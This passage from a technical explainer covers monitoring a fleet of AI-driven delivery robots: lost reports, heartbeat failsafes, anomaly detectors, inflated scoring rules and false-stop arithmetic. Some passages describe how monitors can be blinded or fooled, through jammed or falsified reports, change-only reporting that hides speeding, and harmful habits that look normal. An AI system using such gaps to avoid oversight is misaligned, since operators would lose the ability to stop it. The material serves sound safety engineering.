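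If the report containing the maximum speed is lost, so is the evidence of the lunge. VDA specifies best-effort delivery for status messages, so lost ones are not resent. The sender numbers its messages, however, so a jump from 411 to 413 shows that one is missing. The delivery robot could also report its highest speed over the past ten seconds instead of the past second. Each lunge would then appear in ten consecutive reports, and the monitor would miss it only if all ten were lost.

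Missing reports affect some verdicts more than others. One genuine report of 1.9 m/s proves that the robot broke the speed limit, however many other reports are missing. A record without violations proves much less, because a missing report may have contained one. In *What Can We Monitor Over Unreliable Channels?*, Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister call a verdict trustworthy if it is guaranteed to be correct despite transmission errors. They show that a verdict that is trustworthy after one such error is trustworthy after any number of them, which makes a rule much easier to analyse.

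Reports may also arrive late or in the wrong order. Suppose report 17 shows that the lid has opened, while report 16, which contains the recipient's code, is still on its way. A monitor that must give a verdict immediately will wrongly flag the lid. *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (2019) uses a three-valued logic to account for partial knowledge, so the monitor can postpone its verdict until report 16 arrives. If report 16 is lost, the monitor may never reach a verdict, so the company still has to decide how long a robot may operate without one.

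A rule that compares times from two machines can give the wrong result if their clocks disagree. Suppose a robot must stop within one second of a command. The server sends the command at noon, and the robot stops 1.5 seconds later. If the robot's clock is 0.8 seconds behind the server's, the robot reports that it stopped 0.7 seconds after noon, and the monitor records the deadline as met. Synchronising the clocks reduces this error. Rules about events on the robot alone can avoid it by using only the robot's clock.

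Companies have good reason to send less data, since the fleet's 864 million daily reports, at 200 bytes each, add up to about 173 gigabytes. A common way to do this is to send a value only when it has changed by some minimum amount. If that minimum is 0.2 m/s and the robot last reported 1.4 m/s, it can travel at nearly 1.6 m/s without sending anything. A robot that reports only changes also sends nothing when nothing changes, which looks the same as a radio failure.

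Existing fleets may report much less often than once a second. According to Cybus, whose software connects such robots, VDA's full status message is sent when relevant events occur and at least once every 30 seconds. At 1.5 m/s, a robot travels 45 m in that time. An optional channel carries position and velocity more often, and a monitor for moving robots would need something like it.

### When the reports stop

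A robot may stop reporting because its radio has died, its software has crashed, it is in a tunnel, or someone is deliberately blocking its signal. The monitor can't tell these causes apart from the missing reports alone, so it needs other evidence. If forty robots near one phone mast stop reporting together, the network is the likely cause. If a single robot stops reporting on an open street while its neighbours continue, the cause is more likely to be in or near the robot.

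The delivery robot's one-second report can serve as a heartbeat, a regular signal that lets the server notice when reports stop. The robot also needs a heartbeat from the server. A stop command can't get through a broken connection, so the robot has to detect when the server's heartbeat stops and respond by itself.

ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe* describes how open-source autopilot software for underwater vehicles responds when heartbeats from the operator's ground station stop. After five seconds without one (the default), the vehicle takes the action the operator chose in advance, which may be to do nothing, send a warning, hold its depth, surface or disarm. It does not return to its earlier mode when contact resumes. The failsafe remains inactive if no ground station has ever connected.

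The right waiting time depends on the device. DeltaQuad's *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger* gives a default of 60 seconds, after which the company's drones fly back. A delivery robot moving at 1.5 m/s covers 7.5 m in 5 seconds and 90 m in 60 seconds.

Stopping a device when its reports stop arriving suits one that is safe when still and dangerous when unsupervised, such as a robot arm in a factory cell. An intruder who blocks the arm's reports only causes it to stop. In the delivery fleet, the same policy would let anyone with a jammer stop robots, and ordinary gaps in coverage would stop them far more often. If each of the fleet's 10,000 robots lost contact for more than five seconds twice a day, the policy would cause 20,000 stops a day, some in the middle of a road.

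When reports go missing, it is best to keep a device running if stopping it would do more harm than letting it run unsupervised for a while. A hospital ventilator is one example, since the patient cannot wait for the network to recover. However, an intruder can then disable the remote monitor just by blocking the reports. The ventilator therefore needs its own limits and a bedside alarm that work without a connection.

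The delivery robot is better off continuing for a limited time with reduced powers. VDA's interface has two mechanisms of this kind. A robot that loses its connection completes only the part of its route that the control software has already released. If a robot needs permission to leave its set path, that permission can expire, and the robot then either returns to the path or stops and waits for a person, as configured in advance. According to *Plane Failsafe Function*, ArduPilot's aeroplane software also responds to lost telemetry in two phases, starting with a short failsafe after a time that the operator sets.

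After three seconds without a heartbeat, the robot on the pavement might finish any road crossing it has begun, slow to 0.5 m/s, keep its lid locked and start no new crossing. After another sixty seconds, it would park at the edge of the pavement. It would drive at most about 35 m unsupervised, not counting the crossing. Full powers should return only after a period of unbroken contact. Otherwise, a jammer could keep the robot moving indefinitely by letting one heartbeat through every minute. The company would also have to map known dead zones and allow more time there, since a 40 m underpass takes 80 seconds at 0.5 m/s.

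### From reports to a verdict

ITU's *Intelligent anomaly detection system for Internet of things* (2024) describes a monitor for connected devices, covering each step from the monitor's input to its output. (ITU is the United Nations agency for telecommunications, and this report is informative, not a binding standard.) Devices such as smart lights and door sensors send their messages through a gateway, because many are too simple to analyse data themselves. A switch in the gateway captures the traffic for a detection module, which uses data such as the number of packets per second and the one-way delay, the time a packet takes to travel from the sensor to the system.

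Two detectors then examine the traffic. One applies rules written by security experts and labels each item as normal or an attack. The other is a machine-learning model trained on those labels. If either detector finds an attack, the module labels the traffic as an attack. ITU claims that adding the model reduces both false alarms and misses. But it can reduce only the misses, because the module still labels traffic as an attack whenever the first detector wrongly flags it. The model may also learn the first detector's mistakes.

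ITU tested four learning methods on recorded traffic that consisted almost entirely of attacks. For three of the methods, the test set had 1,467,409 records, of which only 193 were normal. One method, LightGBM, had an accuracy that rounded to 100%, but it labelled 118 of the 193 normal records as attacks. It made 225 errors, more than the 193 that would result from labelling every record an attack. Two other methods, random forest and AdaBoost, made one error each, but 193 normal records are too few to predict how often these methods would raise false alarms on healthy devices.

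For the delivery robot, the bigger limitation is that ITU's design analyses only network activity. It could detect an intruder flooding the network but not a speeding robot, because a robot that sends one report of the same size every second produces the same traffic at 1.9 m/s as at 1.4 m/s.

Appliance makers have filed patents on designs that analyse the device's operation instead. *Artificial intelligence device and method of diagnosing malfunction using operation log* (Han, 2022), a patent granted to LG, describes a device that logs its operating state and factors in its surroundings. The device's processor uses an AI model to classify the log as normal or as a symptom of malfunction, then controls the device accordingly. Logging the surroundings can separate cases that otherwise look alike. For example, a refrigerator's compressor may run for hours because it is failing or because the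 kitchen is hot, and the room temperature helps to tell which. *Method and Apparatus for Managing Operation Data of Appliance for Failure Prediction* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024), a patent application for Samsung, describes running the analysis on a server.

LG also offers a commercial service that detects faults in air conditioners. According to KED Global, a Korean business news outlet, the service uses AI to analyse parts such as the fan, motor and compressor. When it detects an anomaly, LG's maintenance company notifies the customer and sends an engineer. LG calls the detection highly accurate, but KED Global gives no error rate and doesn't mention an automatic stop.

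### What detailed reports reveal about people

More detailed reports also reveal more about the people around a device. A robot that sends its position every second produces 86,400 positions a day, and each stop at a door shows where a customer lives and when somebody was at home. Camera images also show passers-by who are not customers. VDA's interface does not cover data protection, so the company has to arrange it separately.

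In a home, the residents' habits can serve as the specification. Yamauchi, Ohsita and colleagues propose a way to detect attackers who operate household devices. Their monitor learns the sequences of events that normally occur under various conditions, then compares each new operation with them. If the heating comes on without any of the events that usually precede it, the monitor can flag an attack. The method requires learning the household's routine, and a thief who obtained that information could work out when the house is usually empty.

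Some owners will block the reports. The monitor cannot distinguish a blocked report from one missing for any other reason, so a device that shuts down when reports stop would also shut down for an owner who only wanted privacy.

The company can limit the exposure by processing most of the data on the robot. The robot could keep the last thirty seconds of video, overwrite it continuously and upload it only after a trip. It could also check its own position against the map and report only whether it is on a permitted path. This protects customers' addresses much better than sending every position, but it leaves the server with no position data to check the robot's report against.

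## Detecting a departure from expected behaviour

A healthy robot never reports exactly what its specification predicts, because sensors are noisy, pavements are uneven, and two robots of the same model draw slightly different currents. A written rule, including one in temporal logic, already sets the limit of acceptable behaviour. Where no such rule applies, engineers must choose how the monitor measures a difference and how large a difference it should flag.

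| Method | Input | Calculation | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | One reported value | Compare it with a limit | Yes or no | Misses a small, lasting change |
| Residual | One reported value and the conditions that affect it | Subtract the predicted value | A difference | Flags whatever the prediction leaves out, such as wind |
| Mahalanobis distance | Several related values | Measure the distance from the average report, allowing for how the values vary together | One distance | Accepts a point halfway between two normal groups |
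| Cumulative sum (CUSUM) | One value over time | Add up the excess over the normal mean | A running total | Adds up harmless changes too |
| Autoencoder | Many values at once | Compress the report, rebuild it and compare | A reconstruction error | Rebuilds some faults well and some new but harmless reports badly |
| Network-range monitor | Values inside the AI's neural network | Check them against the ranges seen in training | Accept or reject | Accepts combinations that lie in range but never occurred |

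### One signal, with and without a prediction

A fixed threshold, such as the delivery robot's 15-ampere limit on motor current, is of little use when healthy readings vary more than a fault changes them. Suppose a healthy motor draws 3 A, plus 0.8 A for each per cent of slope and 0.05 A for each kilogram of load. With 20 kg on board, it draws 4 A on level ground and 8 A on a 5% slope. A worn bearing that increases the current by a fifth raises the level-ground figure to 4.8 A. Any limit low enough to detect the worn bearing there would also stop every healthy robot climbing the 5% slope.

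The *residual* takes the hill out of the comparison. It is the reported value x minus the predicted value x̂:

r(t) = x(t) − x̂(t)

The worn robot on level ground has a residual of 4.8 − 4.0 = 0.8 A, and the healthy robot on the hill has a residual of 8.0 − 8.0 = 0 A. A limit of 0.6 A on the residual flags the worn robot but not the healthy one.

Any error in the prediction also appears in the residual. Soft tyres, snow and headwinds all raise the current, so they look like faults if the formula omits them. Predicting each reading from the one before is a more awkward mistake. When the bearing fails and the current jumps from 4.0 to 4.8 A, the residual is 0.8 A for one second. The prediction then becomes 4.8 A as well, and the residual returns to zero even though the fault remains.

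### Several signals at once

Some faults leave every signal in its usual range and disturb only the relation between them. On level ground, speed and motor current normally rise together, so a robot that draws a high current while moving slowly may have a dragging brake. The *Mahalanobis distance* d measures how far a report lies from the average one, allowing for such relations:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

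Here x is the list of reported values and μ the list of their averages. Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each signal varies and how closely each pair varies together. With only two signals the formula is easier to read. If z₁ and z₂ are their distances from average in standard deviations (the usual measure of spread), and ρ is their correlation, then

d² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

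Suppose the correlation ρ between speed and current is 0.9. If a robot's speed and current are both 1.5 standard deviations above average, its squared Mahalanobis distance is d² = 0.45 ÷ 0.19 ≈ 2.4, so d is about 1.5. If a second robot's current is 1.5 standard deviations above average but its speed is 1.5 below, d² = 8.55 ÷ 0.19 = 45, and d is about 6.7. A limit of three standard deviations on each signal would pass both robots, while a limit of 3.44 on d would flag only the second. If the signals are normally distributed, this limit on d has the same false-alarm rate as a three-standard-deviation limit on one signal.

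The method assumes that normal reports form a single cluster around their average. If the robots drive either empty or with 20 kg, the reports form two clusters, and the average lies between them at about 10 kg. A robot that has lost half its load then looks normal. Engineers can avoid this by using several clusters and measuring each report's distance to the nearest one.

### Adding up small differences

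Suppose a healthy robot on level ground draws 4.0 A on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 A. A bearing that is starting to wear may add only 0.2 A. A threshold three standard deviations above the healthy mean would be 4.6 A, and nearly all readings from the robot with the worn bearing would fall below it.

The *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, adds up the excess from one reading to the next:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + x(t) − μ − k)

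The monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h. Here x(t) is the new reading, μ is the normal mean, and k is an allowance that keeps ordinary noise from building up. Taking the maximum with zero stops S from falling below zero during a long healthy period and hiding a later fault. Engineers usually set k to half the shift they want to detect quickly, which is 0.1 A here. In the following calculation, h is 1.0 A, or five standard deviations, and the bearing starts to wear after the second reading.

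| Reading | Motor current x (A) | x − 4.0 − 0.1 | S (A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 0.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 4.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 4.0 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 4.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 7 | 4.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 4.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 9 | 4.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 4.0 | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| 11 | 4.4 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 12 | 4.3 | 0.2 | 1.1 (alarm) |

No reading comes near 4.6 A, but S passes 1.0 A on the tenth reading after the change. Over the ten readings since S was last zero, it rose by an average of 1.1 ÷ 10 = 0.11 A per reading, so the new mean is about 4.0 + 0.1 + 0.11 = 4.21 A.

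*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, works through a similar case with random numbers. The mean rises by about 1.3 standard deviations after the seventh value. None of the fifteen values crosses the fixed limits, but the CUSUM signals a change at the twelfth.

The textbook also gives the average number of readings before an alarm. Its CUSUM uses k = 0.5 and h = 5 standard deviations, as in the example above, but runs one sum for rises and another for falls.

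| Lasting shift in the mean (standard deviations) | Fixed limits at 3 standard deviations | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370.40 | 465.44 |
| 0.5 | 155.22 | 38.00 |
| 1 | 43.89 | 10.38 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 4.01 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 2.57 |

The CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast as the fixed limits do, and raises fewer false alarms. The fixed limits are slightly faster for a shift of three standard deviations, so factories often run both, according to the textbook.

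These settings are ordinary, and SigmaXL's *CUSUM ARL*, a calculator for average run lengths, uses the same k and h by default. In a factory that measures one part an hour, 465 readings take more than nineteen days, and someone spends a few minutes checking each false alarm. A delivery robot that reports once a second sends 465 reports in less than eight minutes. It would cause about 186 false alarms a day (86,400 ÷ 465), or about 93 if the company watched only for rises. Settings chosen for alerting a person are therefore useless for automatic shutdown, because they would stop the machine too often.

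Raising h helps far more than one might expect. According to Siegmund's approximation, a standard formula for these averages, a CUSUM that watches only for rises behaves like this at one reading a second:

| h (standard deviations) | Average time to a false alarm | Average time to detect a shift of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 minutes | 10 seconds |
| 10 | 1.6 days | 20 seconds |
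| 15 | 243 days | 30 seconds |

The time to a false alarm grows exponentially with the alarm threshold h, while the detection delay grows only in proportion to it. An extra twenty seconds of delay hardly matters for a worn bearing.

The formula assumes that the readings are independent and normally distributed with a known mean. Real motor current will not meet these assumptions, so the 243 days should not be taken as a forecast. For example, a headwind that adds 0.3 A for a minute raises sixty readings in a row. After the allowance, each reading adds about 0.2 A to S, or about 12 A in total, and the highest limit in the table is 3 A. Applying the CUSUM to residuals instead of raw current removes the effects that the prediction covers, such as slope and load. To allow for the other effects, engineers have to set h from long recordings of healthy robots.

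The textbook describes a refinement that suits a robot returning to service after a repair that may not have worked. If S starts at h/2 instead of zero, the average time to detect a shift of one standard deviation falls from 10.38 to 6.35 readings. The average time to a false alarm falls only from 465 to 430 readings.

### Detectors that learn what is normal

An *autoencoder* is a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then rebuilds the input from them. A company might train one to compress the twenty values in a robot's report into four. Four numbers are enough only if the network makes use of relations that hold in normal operation, such as the one between slope, load and current. When a fault breaks such a relation, the rebuilt values x̂ᵢ usually differ from the reported values xᵢ. The detector's output is the reconstruction error

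e = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

where Σᵢ means adding up over all the values in the report. Engineers typically set the alarm limit so that, say, 99% of normal reports fall below it. Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, an autoencoder can learn curved relations and several separate groups of normal reports.

*From Patterns to Threats* (2026) trained an autoencoder to find attacks in Edge-IIoTset, a dataset of network traffic from connected devices. Averaged over five runs, 96% of its alarms were correct, but it detected only 73% of the attacks. The reported averages imply that it flagged about 1.1% of the normal records. At one report a second, that rate would produce about 950 false alarms per robot per day.

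A likely reason for such misses is that some attacks closely resemble normal traffic. *EcoDefender* (2025) combines an autoencoder with an isolation forest, a method that scores how easily a data point can be separated from the others, and runs both on Raspberry Pi computers serving as gateways. Its AUC was 98.6% for traffic using the UDP protocol but 92.7% for TCP, where attacks often resemble benign patterns. (The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a more anomalous score than randomly chosen normal traffic. A detector that guesses scores 50%.)

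The choice of normal data used to train a detector can matter more than the amount. Hamza and colleagues, whose detector Korkmaz, Bicakci and Uzunay (2026) adapted in *Closing the Loop*, found that a model trained on two days of normal traffic was less than 50% accurate. Adding a third day, which contained normal states missing from the first two, raised the accuracy above 96%. A delivery company that trained its detector only in June would probably have the same problem at the first frost, because the training data would not include normal behaviour in cold weather.

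Meidan and colleagues' N-BaIoT already used this approach in 2018, training autoencoders on normal traffic from commercial devices to detect Mirai and BASHLITE, two kinds of malware that take over such devices.

### Checking inside the AI's network

A monitor on the robot can also read the internal values of the AI's neural network and use them to recognise inputs unlike those in the training data, for which the network's answers are least dependable. One method uses the on-off patterns of neurons described earlier. Another records the range of each neuron's values during training and rejects any decision for which a value falls outside its range.

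*Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) illustrates the method with two neurons and five training inputs. Each input produces a pair of values, one from each neuron. Over the five inputs in order, the first neuron's values are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0, and the second neuron's are 0.5, 1.0, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.3. The first neuron therefore ranges from 0.1 to 1.0 and the second from 0.2 to 1.0. These ranges form a box, and the monitor accepts any pair inside it. It would therefore accept (0.9, 0.9), although no training input produced a similar pair.

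Engineers can fix this by grouping similar pairs and drawing a box around each group. The first three pairs fit in one small box and the last two in another. If a grid divides the original box into 25 cells, the two small boxes touch only seven, or 28%, and (0.9, 0.9) falls outside both. Smaller boxes also reject more harmless inputs, so engineers have to choose how finely to divide the data.

Wu and colleagues also draw boxes around the values that occurred when the network made mistakes. If a new input falls only in boxes from correct decisions, the monitor accepts the decision. If it falls in boxes of both kinds, the verdict is "uncertain". In all other cases, the monitor rejects the decision. The delivery robot might respond to an uncertain verdict by slowing down instead of stopping.

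A range check does not identify what went wrong. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) try to do so for robots whose AI turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. They use a *sparse autoencoder*, which represents the network's internal values as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then match features to events such as "the gripper is near the bowl" or "the gripper will close next", and keep a match only if it also holds on attempts not used to choose it. If the feature for the gripper closing next is active but the one for it being near the bowl is not, the AI is probably about to close the gripper too early.

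The monitor records how often each named feature is active and how often it switches on and off. A weighted sum of these numbers gives a failure score, and the alarm sounds when the score stays above a limit for several frames. Setting the weights requires examples of failed attempts, which the range monitors don't need.

### Results on devices and robots

Korkmaz and colleagues tested a detector that disconnects a device from its network without human approval, the arrangement closest to an automatic stop. The device was a Raspberry Pi with a motion sensor, running a program that generated normal traffic by choosing at random among seven kinds of request. The detector counted packets and bytes every minute, computed statistics over the latest four minutes and scored their distance from six clusters of normal behaviour. It also scored traffic volume and the use of particular protocols, and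 the highest of the three scores determined the verdict. The researchers then launched eight types of attack at three intensities, each for two minutes.

Ahmed and colleagues tested their monitor on several AI systems in simulation and on one of them with a physical arm. In the simulation summarised below, they moved and rotated objects so that about 30% of attempts failed. On the physical arm, the AI had to put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot.

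| Test | Detected | False alarms | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network attacks on one Raspberry Pi | 24 of 24 attacks | 4 of 137 normal one-minute windows | Two to three minutes to the alarm, then 0.34 s to disconnect |
| Simulated robot, four tasks | 99% of failed attempts | 3% of successful attempts | Median of 10 control steps after the failure began |
| One physical arm, stove task | 8 of 11 failed attempts | 1 of 8 successful attempts | Median of 2 s before the operator stopped the arm |

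The 0.34 seconds that Korkmaz and colleagues report is measured from the alarm. Their alarm requires three anomalous one-minute windows in a row, so it comes at least two minutes after an attack begins, when a two-minute attack is already over. This delay may be acceptable for a device that would otherwise keep attacking others for weeks, but a delivery robot moving at 1.5 m/s travels 180 m in two minutes.

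The physical-arm result is much weaker than the simulated one, partly because there were only 19 attempts. The 8 of 11 also came from the best of several versions that the researchers had fixed in advance. The results for their main monitor, and for a comparison monitor that used all the internal values, were statistically compatible with guessing. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the recordings, in which the operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, so only 9 to 14% of its frames showed the failure. In a second task, stacking cups, the best version caught every attempt that failed on the second cup but none that failed on the first, because the first-cup failures ended before reaching any state that the monitor had learned.

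The monitor's written explanations were less reliable than its alarms. In the stove task, they named the right failure in 3 of the 8 cases the researchers could score. A company could use such explanations to decide which recordings to watch first, but not which kind of stop a robot needs.

The three false-alarm rates aren't comparable, because one is measured per minute and the other two per attempt. False alarms in four of 137 one-minute windows would be about 42 a day for a device that runs continuously, before the rule of three in a row removes some. A false alarm on one successful attempt in eight could mean dozens a day for a busy arm and none for an idle one.

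### Scoring rules that inflate results

The same recordings can also give very different detection rates, depending on how detections are counted. Korkmaz and colleagues report detecting all 24 attacks (100%) and 115 of the 118 windows affected by an attack (97.5%). That difference is small, but it becomes much larger under a scoring rule called *point adjustment*, which many studies of time-series data have used. If the detector flags even one moment of a fault, the rule counts every moment of that fault as detected.

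Suppose a recording of 10,000 seconds contains one fault that lasts 1,000 seconds. A worthless detector flags 1% of all seconds at random, which gives about 10 alarms during the fault and 90 outside it. Studies often combine precision P (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall R (the share of fault seconds flagged) into a single score:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

| Scoring | Recall | Precision | F1 |
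|---|---|---|---|
| Each second separately | 10 of 1,000 (1%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 0.02 |
| With point adjustment | 1,000 of 1,000 (100%) | 1,000 of 1,090 (92%) | 0.96 |

The random detector is almost certain to score this well, because the chance that it misses all 1,000 seconds is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Longer faults are easier to get full credit for. The 90 false alarms barely affect the score, because the rule counts ten correct alarms as a thousand.

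Point adjustment also ignores delay. An alarm in the last second of a fault counts as much as one in the first, although the robot may have hit someone in between. For an automatic stop, it makes more sense to score each fault once, as detected only if the alarm comes before a deadline, and to report the number of false alarms per hour of operation. The detector that caught all 24 attacks would not have caught any of them within a one-minute deadline.

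An AUC has a similar limitation because it averages over all possible alarm limits, most of which would stop healthy devices far too often. *EcoDefender*'s AUC of 96.3% for all traffic combined therefore doesn't determine how many attacks it would detect at a limit that allows only one false alarm a month.

### Unusual is not the same as unsafe

Apart from the fixed limits and the monitor trained on failed attempts, all these detectors measure how far a report is from normal operation. Using them to stop a robot assumes that unusual behaviour is dangerous and that usual behaviour is safe. Cheng and colleagues describe distance from the training data as an indirect check on correctness.

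If a cyclist swerves onto the pavement, the robot should brake hard and steer sharply towards a wall. This puts its motor current and steering rate far outside the range seen in several weeks of ordinary deliveries, so the Mahalanobis distance and the reconstruction error both jump. If the monitor then cuts the motors, the robot may stop in the cyclist's path.

A detector can also fail to raise an alarm about a harmful habit that was present throughout training. The shortcut across the cycle lane, for example, gets a low anomaly score, and collecting more data from the same routes would only make it look more normal. Korkmaz and colleagues kept attacks out of their training data by discarding every window near one, but they could do so because they had launched the attacks themselves. A delivery company doesn't know in advance which of its recordings contain a harmful habit.

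The standard for acceptable behaviour can also change while the reports stay the same. Naveed and colleagues distinguish *data drift*, a change in the inputs, from *concept drift*, a change in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. Snow causes data drift, which a detector can flag. Concept drift occurs if the city bans robots from a street they have always used. The robots' reports don't change, so the detector continues to treat the route as normal.

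Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) point out in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* that a pure novelty detector triggers in any new situation, even one that the AI can handle. Their system therefore also checks whether the AI is uncertain about what to do next. It has the AI generate many possible movements from the same observation. If half of them pass a bollard on the left and half on the right, the movements differ greatly, but each belongs to a clear plan. If they spread out in all directions, including straight at the bollard, the AI is uncertain. The system raises an alarm only if both the novelty and the uncertainty, each added up over a short period, exceed their limits. In five simulated and real environments, it distinguished failures from harmless novelty better than earlier methods.

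If each detector catches 90% of failures, a monitor that requires both signs may catch as few as 80%. The monitor in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) instead raises an alarm when either of two detectors does. One detects erratic changes in the planned movements, and the other uses an AI model that interprets images to judge whether the robot is making progress on its task. Together they catch failures that one alone would miss, such as a robot smoothly and consistently doing the wrong thing. But if each raises a false alarm in 5% of successful attempts, the combination may do so in up to 10%.

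Even a perfect failure detector of this kind would not reliably detect danger, because Ahmed and colleagues count an attempt as failed only if the robot never reaches the last stage of its task. The detector would flag a robot that harmlessly leaves the lid beside the pot, but not one that knocks over a bystander's coffee while completing the task.

For the delivery fleet, an anomaly score is therefore a better reason to slow down or alert a person than to cut the motors. The limits that trigger a full stop should be on quantities closely tied to harm, such as speed and distance to the nearest person. Any detector that can interrupt an evasive manoeuvre should be tested on recordings of correct ones. A person has to watch recordings of the cycle-lane shortcut and judge it harmful before the company can write a rule against it.

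## False stops and how to limit them

The 10,000 delivery robots send 864 million reports a day. Even if the monitor wrongly trips on only one healthy report in a million, it causes 864 false stops a day, or about one per robot every twelve days. If staff spend ten minutes investigating each stop, that adds up to 144 hours of work a day.

Real faults are far rarer. Suppose that one report a day, across the whole fleet, comes from a robot that is really misbehaving, and that the monitor has a 95% chance of tripping on it. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a stop is justified:

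P(F | T) = P(T | F) · P(F) / [P(T | F) · P(F) + P(T | H) · P(H)]

F means that the report comes from a faulty robot, H that it comes from a healthy one, and T that the monitor trips. The vertical bar means "given". P(F) is 1 in 864 million, and P(H) is almost exactly 1. Multiplying the top and bottom by 864 million turns the probabilities into daily counts:

0.95 / (0.95 + 864) ≈ 0.0011

So only about 0.11% of stops (one in 910) are justified. A more sensitive monitor would hardly help, since catching every fault would raise that share only to 0.12%. For half the stops to be justified, the monitor would have to trip on no more than about one healthy report in 900 million.

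### The same arithmetic for drivers

The US road-safety agency, NHTSA, has a similar problem with a technology that Congress wants in new cars. The technology would detect an impaired driver without the driver having to do anything, and then prevent or limit driving. Although it monitors a driver rather than an AI, the same arithmetic applies to its false stops.

NHTSA's February 2026 report to Congress, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology*, puts driving trips in the United States at 227 billion a year. It warns that even 99.9% accuracy could mean "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year, including both drivers wrongly restricted and impaired drivers not stopped. But 0.1% of 227 billion is 227 million, so the agency's lower figure depends on assumptions that the report does not state. If only one car in ten had the technology, for example, there would be about 23 million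 errors.

An earlier NHTSA estimate is closer to the result of simple multiplication. According to the engineering consultancy Exponent, Ann Carlson, then the agency's acting head, said that with nearly a billion trips a day, 99.9% accuracy could still mean a million false positives. That is 0.1% of one day's trips, which would add up to about 365 million false positives a year.

The 2026 report also cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020. If the 99.9% accuracy applied equally to sober and impaired drivers, and every car had the technology, it would stop nearly all of the 127 million impaired trips and about 227 million sober ones. Roughly 36% of the stops would be justified, compared with 0.11% for the robots, even though the assumed false-trip rate is a thousand times higher. The share is higher because about one trip in 1,800 involves an impaired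 driver, while only one robot report in 864 million comes from a faulty robot. NHTSA adds that it knows of no technology that claims to come close to 99.9%.

### Waiting for repeated alarms

The simplest remedy is to ignore a single alarm and trip only after three in a row. Take a much worse detector, which raises a false alarm on 0.1% of healthy reports. If each alarm stopped a robot, the fleet would have 864,000 false stops a day. If the errors are independent, the probability of three in a row is

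0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000000001

or one in a billion, which gives about 0.9 false stops a day.

Errors are rarely independent, because whatever caused one usually lasts longer than a second. A wet sensor is still wet in the next report. Suppose that after a first error, each of the next two has a 50% chance of following. The probability is then

0.001 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.00025

and the fleet has about 216,000 false stops a day. The rule is the same in both calculations, and the results differ by a factor of 250,000. A company that calculates its false-stop rate from the error rate of single reports, without checking how errors cluster, can therefore be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

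Hospital monitors provide some evidence on short-lived alarms. Masabo, Waswa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, recorded 565,413 alarms from devices that measured the pulse and blood oxygen of 49 newborns in a Kenyan hospital, and 87% of the alarms lasted 30 seconds or less. They cite earlier work in which a 15-second delay cut the number of alarms by 70%. But their own devices already had a default 15-second delay, so a longer one might prevent fewer alarms than the 87% suggests. They also inferred that most of the short alarms were harmless, without checking each one against the baby's condition.

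The risk of waiting depends on the device. A robot speeding at 1.9 m/s travels another 3.8 m while the system waits for two more reports. That is acceptable if the fault is a worn bearing, but not if there is an obstacle two metres ahead, so shutdown cannot wait for three reports when the robot breaks a hard limit.

The rule also misses intermittent faults. A robot that speeds for two reports, slows for one and speeds again never produces three alarms in a row. Stopping the robot after any three alarms within five reports would catch this, but would cause about six times as many false stops if errors are independent.

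Waiting for several alarms in a row does not prevent false stops if the reports repeat the same measurement. If each report contains the highest speed of the past ten seconds, one faulty sensor reading causes ten alarms in a row. For that field, the robot must update the maximum only after several high sensor readings.

### Voting among monitors

Instead of asking one monitor three times, the company can ask several monitors once. Let p be the probability that a monitor trips on a healthy report and q the probability that it misses a fault. If the monitors err independently and both numbers are small, these approximations hold:

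| Rule for stopping | False stops | Missed faults | Fleet's false stops if p is one in a million | Missed faults if q is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | p | q | 864 a day | 5% |
| Either of two | 2p | q² | 1,728 a day | 0.25% |
| Both of two | p² | 2q | One in about 3 years | 10% |
| Any two of three | 3p² | 3q² | One in about 13 months | 0.75% |

The 3 in the last row comes from the three pairs of monitors, each of which has a probability of p² of being wrong together. Two of three is the only rule in the table that makes both missed faults and false stops less likely than a single monitor does. This makes it attractive when both are expensive, though the company has to pay for three monitors.

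Independence is again the weak point. If all three monitors read the same wheel sensor, a bad reading misleads all of them. Engineers often represent this by assuming that a share β of each monitor's errors comes from causes that affect every monitor at once. The probability of a false stop under the two-of-three rule is then roughly

3p² + βp

With β at 10%, the second term alone gives 86 false stops a day, compared with one every thirteen months without shared causes. Reducing β to 1% still leaves about nine a day. Adding a fourth or fifth monitor of the same kind would not lower this number, because βp does not depend on how many monitors there are. Using monitors that rely on different evidence does reduce false stops. For the speed limit, one monitor could use the wheel sensor, another the satellite position and a third the camera's view of the passing ground.

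Shared causes of failure also set a minimum rate of missed faults. At a β of 10%, at least 0.5% of faults go undetected by all three monitors. If all three rely on a status report that an intruder has falsified, they all miss the fault.

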